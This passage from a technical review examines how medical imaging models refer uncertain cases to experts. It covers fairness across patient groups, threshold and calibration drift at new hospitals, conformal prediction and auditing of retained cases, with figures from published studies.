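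The largest of them, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), compares patient groups on more than 700,000 chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images. Two chest X-ray collections, each from one hospital, record race. None of 117 models was significantly worse at ranking ill patients above healthy ones in one race group than in another in either collection. But when all groups shared one decision threshold, false-alarm rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference in these models was 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

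Lotfinia and colleagues did not test referral, but this kind of shift in scores would also affect it. Suppose a model refers every patient with a disease probability between 30% and 70%, and its log odds are 1 higher for one group than for another. A healthy patient who would score 20% in the lower-scoring group would score about 40% in the other and be referred to the expert. An ill patient who would score 60% and be referred in the lower-scoring group would score about 80% in the other and be correctly diagnosed by the model. Referral rates would then differ even though the model ranks patients equally well within each group.

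The study also shows why an audit must separate the effects of hospital and race. All 552 Hispanic or Latino patients in the test data and 1,567 of the 2,082 Black patients came from one hospital, while most of the Asian patients came from the other. A difference between scanners could therefore look like a difference between races in the pooled data.

Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) tested referral on skin images in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*. Referring the most uncertain 20% lowered a deep ensemble's error rate from 7.4% on all images to 2.5% on the rest, so the referred images contained about 73% of the errors. The images came from 18 sources, but the training and test images came from the same collection.

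The test set had only three to six malignant lesions each for Fitzpatrick skin types IV and V, and effectively none for type VI, the darkest on the six-point scale. If a model recognized five of six cancers, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. Uncertainty was lower on darker skin, which Koole and colleagues attribute to the near-absence of cancers there. A hospital that looked only at referral rates could mistake this lower uncertainty for good performance.

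Referral can also affect patients unequally depending on their hospital. Images from Royal Prince Alfred Hospital had the highest average uncertainty and the lowest accuracy of all the sources, so its patients would probably be referred most often under a shared threshold. The white background of its images may partly explain the high uncertainty. When the researchers replaced the white with black in 16 images, uncertainty fell with all five methods tested.

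Retinal data have the same problem with small groups. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026), which examines a retinopathy model's explanations by ethnicity, lists 3,995 EyePACS images from Asian patients, of which only four show grade 3 disease. The study set aside 15% of patients for testing, so the expected number of these grade 3 images in the test set was less than one. Several datasets in FOCUS lack demographic data, and Restrepo and colleagues present their group comparisons as descriptive only.

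The ethnicity records could still help explain why referral often failed on Indian photographs in the RETINA benchmark. The EyePACS data contain 3,341 images from patients of Indian origin, 45.5% of them with retinopathy. If referral worked well on these images but poorly on those taken in India, the cause would more likely be equipment, image quality or grading than ancestry.

The accuracy gap also depends on how the groups are defined. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), one network's largest gap was 8.1 points with three skin-tone groups and 11.2 points with six. Splitting a group can never reduce the gap between the best and worst groups, because the accuracy of the whole group is an average of its parts. Accuracy also varies more by chance in smaller groups. Two audits can therefore be compared fairly only if they use the same groups and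 the comparison includes an estimate of the gap that chance alone would produce.

### Separate thresholds for each group

The simplest fix is to give each group its own referral threshold. This could correct a shift in scores like the one Lotfinia and colleagues describe, without retraining the model. Changing the threshold for the whole hospital would not correct it, because the same change would apply to both groups.

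The hospital must first decide what to equalize. Equal referral rates are easy to check. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) compared them across groups for models that predict school pupils' answers. At an overall rate of 20%, the models withheld predictions for 19% to 22% of cases in each gender category, but for 15% to 18% in younger year groups and 22% to 29% in older ones. The paper does not treat the age difference as unfair, because it reflects how hard the predictions are. In the invented example, equal rates of 20% would send only 40 patients from group B to the expert instead of 60, although the model is wrong three times as often in that group.

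Equal error rates on retained cases would be a more useful aim, but a threshold can achieve them only if uncertainty ranks errors well within each group. In group B, the error rate is lower among referred patients than among retained ones. Referring more group B patients might not bring the retained error rate near group A's 3% until the expert reads almost every case in the group.

Some aims also conflict when disease frequency differs between groups. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) notes that a model's answers then generally cannot be equally reliable in both groups and also have the same error rates in both, for ill patients and for healthy ones. In the EyePACS data, 16.5% of images from Asian patients and 45.5% of those from patients of Indian origin show retinopathy. If a model detected 90% of ill patients and cleared 90% of healthy ones in both groups, a positive answer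 would be right 64% of the time for Asian patients and 88% of the time for patients of Indian origin.

A separate threshold for a patient group is imprecise when the group is small. If the model makes five errors among 100 retained patients, the true error rate could plausibly be from under 2% to 11%. With 50 errors among 1,000, the range narrows to about 4% to 6.5%. A hospital with few patients from a group might therefore set that group's threshold based on chance differences.

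The software also needs a record of each patient's group when it selects patients for referral. The skin-image archive that Koole and colleagues used records skin type for only about 15% of images, and only two of Lotfinia and colleagues' six chest X-ray datasets record race. Even with complete records, patients may object to a rule that treats them differently because of race or sex, and the law may restrict it.

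### Training for equal reliability

A different repair changes the training so that a given confidence means the same thing in every group. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, base their method on a condition called sufficiency:

P(disease | features, group A) = P(disease | features, group B)

If the condition holds, knowing the patient's group adds nothing to the diagnosis once the network's features are known. The score can then be calibrated within each group. Lee and colleagues proved that with such a score, a stricter threshold cannot lower any group's accuracy, because it removes the answers least likely to be right within each group.

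To approach this condition, the method trains a separate small classifier for each group on the shared features. It then adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = average of [log q(correct answer | own group's classifier) − log q(correct answer | random group's classifier)]

Here q is the probability that a classifier assigns to the correct answer. The penalty is zero when the classifiers agree, so training pushes the network towards features that predict the answer in the same way in every group. The network needs patients' group labels only during training, because one joint classifier makes the final predictions.

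Lee and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. They measured precision, the share of positive answers that are right, and averaged the gap between two groups over all referral rates.

| Dataset and training method | Average accuracy over referral rates | Average precision gap |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert-device, ordinary | 92.9% | 6.4 points |
| CheXpert-device, group DRO | 93.3% | 8.0 points |
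| CheXpert-device, equal reliability | 93.4% | 3.1 points |
| Adult income data, ordinary | 93.1% | 22.0 points |
| Adult income data, group DRO | 91.1% | 11.6 points |
| Adult income data, equal reliability | 88.7% | 2.1 points |

The method halved the gap on the X-rays without reducing accuracy, but accuracy on the income data fell by more than four points. That drop may be unusually large because the researchers had removed all but 50 of the high earners of one sex from the income data to create a strong bias.

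The guarantee applies to patients without a device as a whole, not separately to the ill ones among them, which matters for screening. As in the intensive-care example, a perfectly calibrated model can still give ill patients a low probability and clear them without referral. Precision does not count these patients because it is calculated only from positive answers. The worst group in Lee and colleagues' study was healthy patients with a device, whereas Jones and colleagues were most concerned about ill patients without one.

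The same idea extends to models that predict a number, such as a score for Alzheimer's disease. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) requires every group's mean squared error to fall as the model retains fewer cases. It proves that sufficient features guarantee this if the model predicts the true average outcome for those features and uses the true variance as its uncertainty, but a trained network only estimates that average and variance.

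None of these studies tested its correction at a new hospital, where the relation between features and disease can change more for one patient group than for another. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study of X-rays, skin images and retinal images by Yang and colleagues, in which models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new test datasets.

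## Adjusting referral thresholds and workload at a new hospital

A hospital that installs a referral system must decide how uncertain the model has to be before a case goes to an expert. It can keep the developer's threshold and accept whatever workload results, or keep the developer's referral rate and adjust the threshold to match. Most of the fixes that researchers have tested on real changes in hospitals, scanners or patients refine one of these two rules.

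### Fixed threshold or fixed referral rate

A hospital that keeps the original threshold needs no local data, but it learns its workload only after it starts using the system. The threshold meant to retain half of the thyroid images retained a fifth at the second site. Most RETINA models would probably have referred too few Indian patients. But the thresholds that Dolezal and colleagues fixed for lung-cancer slides worked in outside hospitals, although the share of patients retained varied.

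A hospital can keep its referral rate fixed using a batch of local images without diagnoses. The software scores the images, and the hospital sets the threshold so that, for example, the top 20% of scores exceed it. With a batch of 400 images, chance alone could put the later referral rate anywhere between about 16% and 24%. This rule's weakness is that the expert reads the same share of cases however difficult they are.

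| Change at the new hospital | Home threshold | Home referral rate |
|---|---|---|
| More patients are hard to diagnose | Referrals rise, as they should | The model keeps cases that the home site would have referred |
| A new scanner raises every uncertainty score equally | Referrals rise without good reason | The order of the cases is unchanged, so the rule still works |
| A new scanner lowers every uncertainty score equally | Too few referrals | The order of the cases is unchanged, so the rule still works |
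| Uncertainty no longer ranks errors | Referral misses errors | Referral misses errors |

Uncertainty scores can be higher because patients are harder to diagnose or because the scanner inflates the scores, so a hospital can't choose which rule to follow from the scores alone. It also needs diagnoses for some local cases, or reliable knowledge of what has changed.

### A breast-screening threshold from 2016

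Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a threshold for Google's mammography model at 12 London screening sites. For about two months in 2023 and 2024, the model read examinations alongside the usual readers, without affecting any patient's care. It gives each examination a cancer score and recommends recalling the patient for further tests if the score exceeds the threshold. This threshold can fail at a new site in the same way as one for uncertainty-based referral, although the score includes no Bayesian estimate of uncertainty and the threshold does not decide referral to an expert.

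The team used data from 2016 to set the first threshold for each of the two screening services. After about two weeks, they reset each threshold using the observed recall rates.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, threshold from 2016 data | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Model, after the reset | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

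The goal was to keep the model's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Resetting the threshold achieved this at one service but missed it by more than three points at the other. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the model still ranked the examinations well and the problem was the threshold.

Newer equipment was one likely cause. In the older data, the model recalled 10.9% of women examined on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% of those examined on its older one. Few studies could have found this difference, because most test an algorithm at one site with one device (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*). Kelly and colleagues also mention that the human readers had changed their habits since 2016 and that the patient mix differed.

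A threshold that is too low creates more work for the panel that decides cases where the model and the human reader disagree. In a simulation on past examinations, using the model as the second reader cut human readings before the panel stage by 46% but raised the panel's readings by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408.

The hospitals could measure recall within weeks, but measuring errors took much longer. Screening found only 73 cancers in the whole trial. Kelly and colleagues estimate that it takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, to measure performance to within five percentage points in any one group of patients. At the trial's cancer rate, finding 150 cancers would take about 19,000 examinations.

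The system also excluded examinations with missing views, undersized images or breast implants before they reached the model, and these would still need two human readers. This check catches some unsuitable images, but it can't flag a good image that the model misreads.

### Recalibration with local diagnoses

If a hospital has diagnoses for some of its own images, it can recalibrate the model. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a common method adjusts the log odds with two numbers, a and b, chosen to fit the local cases:

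new log odds = a × old log odds + b

Temperature scaling uses only a, so with two classes it leaves the order of referral unchanged. Adding b can change who is referred. In the earlier example, a shift of 1 in the log odds for one patient group changed which patients went to the expert. If a new scanner raised everyone's log odds by 1, setting b to −1 would undo the change. But if the scanner made the scores of ill and healthy patients overlap, no choice of a and b could separate them.

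A hospital can fit two numbers with few cases, but it needs many to check the result. It needs diagnoses for about 450 retained cases to estimate a 5% error rate among them to within two percentage points. The thyroid study's probability cut-offs, which came from 400 images, were unstable even on data from the home site. A hospital can also use local diagnoses to choose between models, as Band and colleagues did with 733 photographs from India.

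### Matching the scores without diagnoses

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) proposed a correction that needs only unlabelled images, in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. It replaces each score from the new scanner with the score of the same rank from the original scanner. For example, if 0.70 is higher than 90% of cancer scores on the new scanner, and 0.40 was higher than 90% on the original scanner, then 0.70 becomes 0.40. The hospital then applies the original threshold to the corrected scores.

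The team trained a network on British mammograms and set the threshold so that sensitivity and specificity were equal on images from a Hologic scanner. They tested it on images from three other manufacturers' scanners. A second network classified tissue patches from two new hospitals in the Camelyon17 dataset. The table gives sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for random guessing.

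| Test data | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto mammograms, Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens mammograms, UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE mammograms, UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| Tissue patches, first new hospital | 0.868 | 0.864 |
| Tissue patches, second new hospital | 0.859 | 0.863 |

The correction produced a large gain only on the Hungarian scanner. In the other tests, it largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity but did not improve their sum. Restoring the balance still matters because a screening programme may have approved the model for a particular one.

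About 250 unlabelled mammography cases from the new scanner were enough for the method, and many screening sites collect 500 within days. The team also simulated a software update that sharpened the images. The update suddenly shifted the balance, and a correction based on the previous two weeks of cases soon restored it. A hospital with several scanners would correct each one separately.

Roschewitz and colleagues did not test referral, but their correction makes the share of cases between any two scores the same as at the home hospital, including the share in a referral band around 50%. The method is therefore a fixed-rate rule applied to every score at once, and it also fails when the proportion of ill patients changes. Suppose a perfect model flags exactly the 10% of home patients who are ill. At a hospital where 20% are ill, only the top 10% of scores exceed the threshold after the correction,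 so the model misses half of the ill patients.

The correction assumes that the disease is about as common at the new site as at the home site, or that the hospital knows how common it is and resamples the home cases to match. The AUC must also not have fallen at the new site, because the correction keeps the disease scores in the same order and so cannot raise it. The researchers advise against automatic correction when nobody knows why the scores have changed.

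### Measuring how unfamiliar a hospital is

A hospital might first want a warning that the model will do worse on its patients. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues proposed the Fréchet domain distance for this purpose in *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology* (2023). It compares two collections of slides, whereas the distance scores of González and colleagues compare a single scan with the training data.

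Their network classifies a lymph-node slide by giving more weight, called attention, to some patches than to others. For each slide, the method averages the internal features of the 64 patches with the most attention. It then compares the averages μ and covariances C of these features in the two collections:

distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The first part measures how far apart the means are, and the second measures how much the spreads differ. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, if a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at the home hospital, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 at the new one, the distance is 2.

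The team trained ten networks on Dutch slides and tested them on 302 Swedish ones, both as a whole and in subsets by cancer type and surgical procedure. The drop in performance had an average correlation of 0.70 with the distance, 0.45 with the change in a deep ensemble's average entropy, and −0.29 with the change in a single network's softmax confidence. A hospital that monitored only average confidence would therefore have learned nothing useful.

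The evidence is thin, however. Each correlation comes from a handful of overlapping groups of slides, all from one Swedish hospital, and the researchers found the best number of patches using the same data. The distance also measures only the size of a change, not whether it helps or harms performance. Some changes help, and the networks did better on Swedish ductal cancers than on the Dutch test slides.

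Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that such alarms can be misleading. They applied 30 artificial changes to chest X-rays and tested two networks. An alarm based on internal features went off in 97% of cases, and one based on the networks' outputs went off in 52%. The team then altered the features in a way that could not affect the outputs. The feature alarm went off in all six of these tests and the output alarm in none.

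A change in the model's average output probability best predicted how much worse the probabilities became, but a feature-based measure best predicted the loss of AUC. An alarm is therefore a reason to collect local diagnoses, but a hospital can't use it to set its referral threshold.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from the error rate that a hospital is willing to accept, α, and derives a threshold from labelled cases. The basic version has four steps:

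1. Run the trained model on n labelled cases that it has not seen. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
2. Sort the scores from low to high. The limit is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new image, calculate the same score for every possible diagnosis and keep those at or below the limit.
4. Accept the answer if exactly one diagnosis remains. Refer the image if several remain, or none.

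With 99 labelled cases and α at 10%, the limit is the 90th-lowest score. If that limit is 0.7, an image with a cancer probability of 0.85 scores 0.15 for cancer and 0.85 for benign, so only cancer remains and the model's diagnosis is kept. An image with a cancer probability of 0.6 scores 0.4 for cancer and 0.6 for benign, so both diagnoses remain and the expert reads the image.

The method guarantees that the correct diagnosis is among those kept for at least 90% of new patients, however poor the model is. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new case and the 99 labelled ones is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions, and the correct diagnosis is kept in at least 90 of them. At a new hospital, the model may give correct diagnoses lower probabilities. New scores then fall in the top positions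 more often, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Even at the original hospital, the guarantee applies to all patients together, not just the retained ones. A referred image on which both diagnoses remain possible always counts as a success. If α is 5% and the model retains a quarter of the images, up to 20% of its retained answers could therefore be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

#### Prostate biopsies

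In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested conformal prediction on prostate biopsies, with separate limits for cancer and benign tissue and α set at 0.1%. On 794 biopsies from the home laboratory, the model alone made 14 errors. With conformal prediction, it referred 22% of the biopsies and made one error. Randomly referring the same share would have left about 11 errors.

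The team had too few labelled cases to fully support the 99.9% guarantee. By the rule in step 2, it requires at least 999 cases of each class, and they had 366 with cancer and 471 without. With 366 cancer cases, a method that still gives definite benign answers can guarantee at most about 99.7% for cancers. The result is consistent with this limit, as the one error was among 354 cancers.

The guarantee failed when the scanner or the laboratory changed. In the clearest test, the team scanned the same 449 slides on two machines. The error rates stayed valid with the scanner used in training but exceeded the accepted rate at every level of α with the other scanner. The guarantee also failed on slides from two other laboratories, one of them in Norway.

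Olsson and colleagues use this failure as a warning signal. A statistical test needed 49 slides to detect the change of scanner, and 10 and 12 slides to detect the changes of laboratory. After a warning, a hospital would have to recalibrate with its own labelled cases. Step 2 requires at least 19 labelled cases for an α of 5% and 999 for 0.1%. In practice, the hospital would need more, because a limit set by one extreme case is unstable.

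In another test, on 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue, errors fell from 44 to 3, but the expert had to read 80% of the biopsies. The model gave a correct definite answer for none of the 109 benign biopsies.

#### Retinopathy grades

*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) applies conformal prediction to the five grades of retinopathy. The standard version of the method ignores the order of the grades. If a model gives grades 0 to 4 the probabilities 0.05, 0.40, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.10, the standard version may keep grades 1 and 3 but drop grade 2. The ordinal version starts from the most likely grade and keeps adding the likelier neighbour, so it would start with grade 1, then add grade 2 and then grade 3.

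The team trained and calibrated their networks on the Indian APTOS images and tested them on IDRiD images from another Indian clinic. The table gives coverage for the smallest network they tested. Coverage is the share of images for which the correct grade is among those kept, and the target was 90%. The adaptive version adds up the grades' probabilities, starting with the most likely grade.

| Method | Coverage, APTOS | Coverage, IDRiD | Coverage, IDRiD, severe disease | Grades kept per image, IDRiD |
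|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.39 |
| Adaptive | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.65 |
| Ordinal | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.87 |

Every version met the target at the original site and missed it at the other clinic, with the largest shortfall for severe disease. Severe cases made up about 5% of the training images and 18% of IDRiD. Coverage also fell on the French Messidor-2 images, where a different network was used, to 63.2% for the adaptive version and 67.6% for the ordinal version. Severe cases were no more common in Messidor-2 than in training, so a larger share of them is not the only cause of the drop in coverage.

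The ordinal version helps partly because it keeps more grades. With a larger network and a target of 95%, it covered 94.5% of severe cases in IDRiD but kept three of the five grades on average, so an expert would often still have to make the diagnosis. It also did not improve results for the most severe grade, which has only one neighbouring grade. Hasan and colleagues suggest referring a patient when the highest grade kept reaches a set level, but they did not test this rule.

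### Errors that nobody sees

All the repairs that use diagnoses assume that the hospital can obtain them for a representative sample of its patients. But once referral is running, experts read only the referred cases. In the earlier invented example, the new site refers 200 of 1,000 images, and the hospital would learn that the model was wrong on 45 of them. It would not learn about the 105 errors among the other 800 images, and its records would look the same if there were only 10.

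Some missed diseases are found later, but slowly. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to count the cancers that screening had missed. Recalibrating on the referred cases would not make up for the missing diagnoses, because the model was least certain about those cases and they do not represent the cases that were not referred.

A hospital can postpone the problem by first running the model silently while doctors continue to read every case. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled by Artificial Intelligence* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial in Birmingham, where a commercial mammography model ran alongside the normal double reading for eight months. The human readers recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had breast cancer, so the hospital could check the model's answer for each recalled woman. The model gave only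 a yes or no to recall, so neither this trial nor the London one tested referral by Bayesian uncertainty.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a way to estimate a model's error at a new hospital when even the home hospital has diagnoses for only some patients. They used intensive-care records, not images. The basic idea is to count each labelled home patient more heavily if similar patients are common at the new hospital or rarely receive a diagnosis at home:

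error at new hospital = average over home patients of (p_new ÷ p_home) × (D ÷ π) × error

Here p_new and p_home are how common such patients are at the new and home hospitals, D is 1 if the patient has a diagnosis on record and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that D is 1.

In an invented example, the model is wrong on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older patients. The home hospital has 800 younger patients and 200 older ones. Half of the younger patients and a tenth of the older ones have a diagnosis on record. The new hospital has equal numbers of younger and older patients.

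| Invented example | Patients with a diagnosis | Errors among them | Weight per patient | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 400 | 20 | (0.5 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 0.5 = 1.25 | 25 |
| Older | 20 | 4 | (0.5 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 0.1 = 25 | 100 |

The unweighted error rate among patients with a diagnosis is 24 in 420, or 5.7%. Weighting the errors gives 125 in 1,000, or 12.5%, which is the true rate at the new hospital. But four older patients account for most of the estimate, so one more or one fewer error among them would change it by 2.5 percentage points. Ulichney and Coston therefore combine the weights with a model that predicts the error for each kind of patient, which makes the estimate more stable.

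They tested this on real patient data from American hospitals but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. Their estimate had the least bias at the three hospitals with different patients. They also applied it to real laboratory results, which exist only if a doctor ordered the test. The true error is unknown for those results, so the experiment shows that the methods disagree but not which one is right.

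The method assumes that the recorded features explain who receives a diagnosis, and that the same features indicate the same risk at both hospitals. When Ulichney and Coston broke either assumption in simulations, every estimate became increasingly biased. A new scanner could easily break the second assumption if the features came from images, because the same pixel values might indicate a different risk.

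Weighting also assumes that every kind of patient has some chance of a diagnosis. Referral breaks this assumption by design, because nobody checks patients who fall below the referral threshold. Weighting the patients who were checked cannot make up for these missing diagnoses.

### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, each retained case has a known chance of being selected for diagnosis. If the model is wrong on a share p of retained cases, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 cases and an error rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A hospital that audits 300 cases and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate on retained cases is below about 1%.

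| Retained cases audited | Errors found | Error rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |

Auditing adds a moderate amount of work. If experts already read 200 of every 1,000 images, auditing 5% of the other 800 adds 40 readings. At that rate, reaching 300 audited cases takes 7,500 images, and a hospital that wants the same assurance for each scanner needs to audit 300 cases per scanner.

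An audit of 300 cases is too small for screening. If 0.8% of retained patients have cancer, a model that calls all of them healthy has an error rate of only 0.8%, and about 9% of the time an audit of 300 cases would find no errors. The hospital could sample retained cases with higher cancer scores more heavily and weight the results to account for each case's chance of selection. It would still need to include some of the cases on which the model was most certain, because some of those can be wrong.

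Auditors also find only the errors they recognize. In the British data that Kelly and colleagues studied, the first reader recalled 44% of the women whose cancer was diagnosed at that screening or within the following 39 months. Some of the other cancers were probably not yet visible, but a second reader or later follow-up would reveal some cancers that a single auditor misses.
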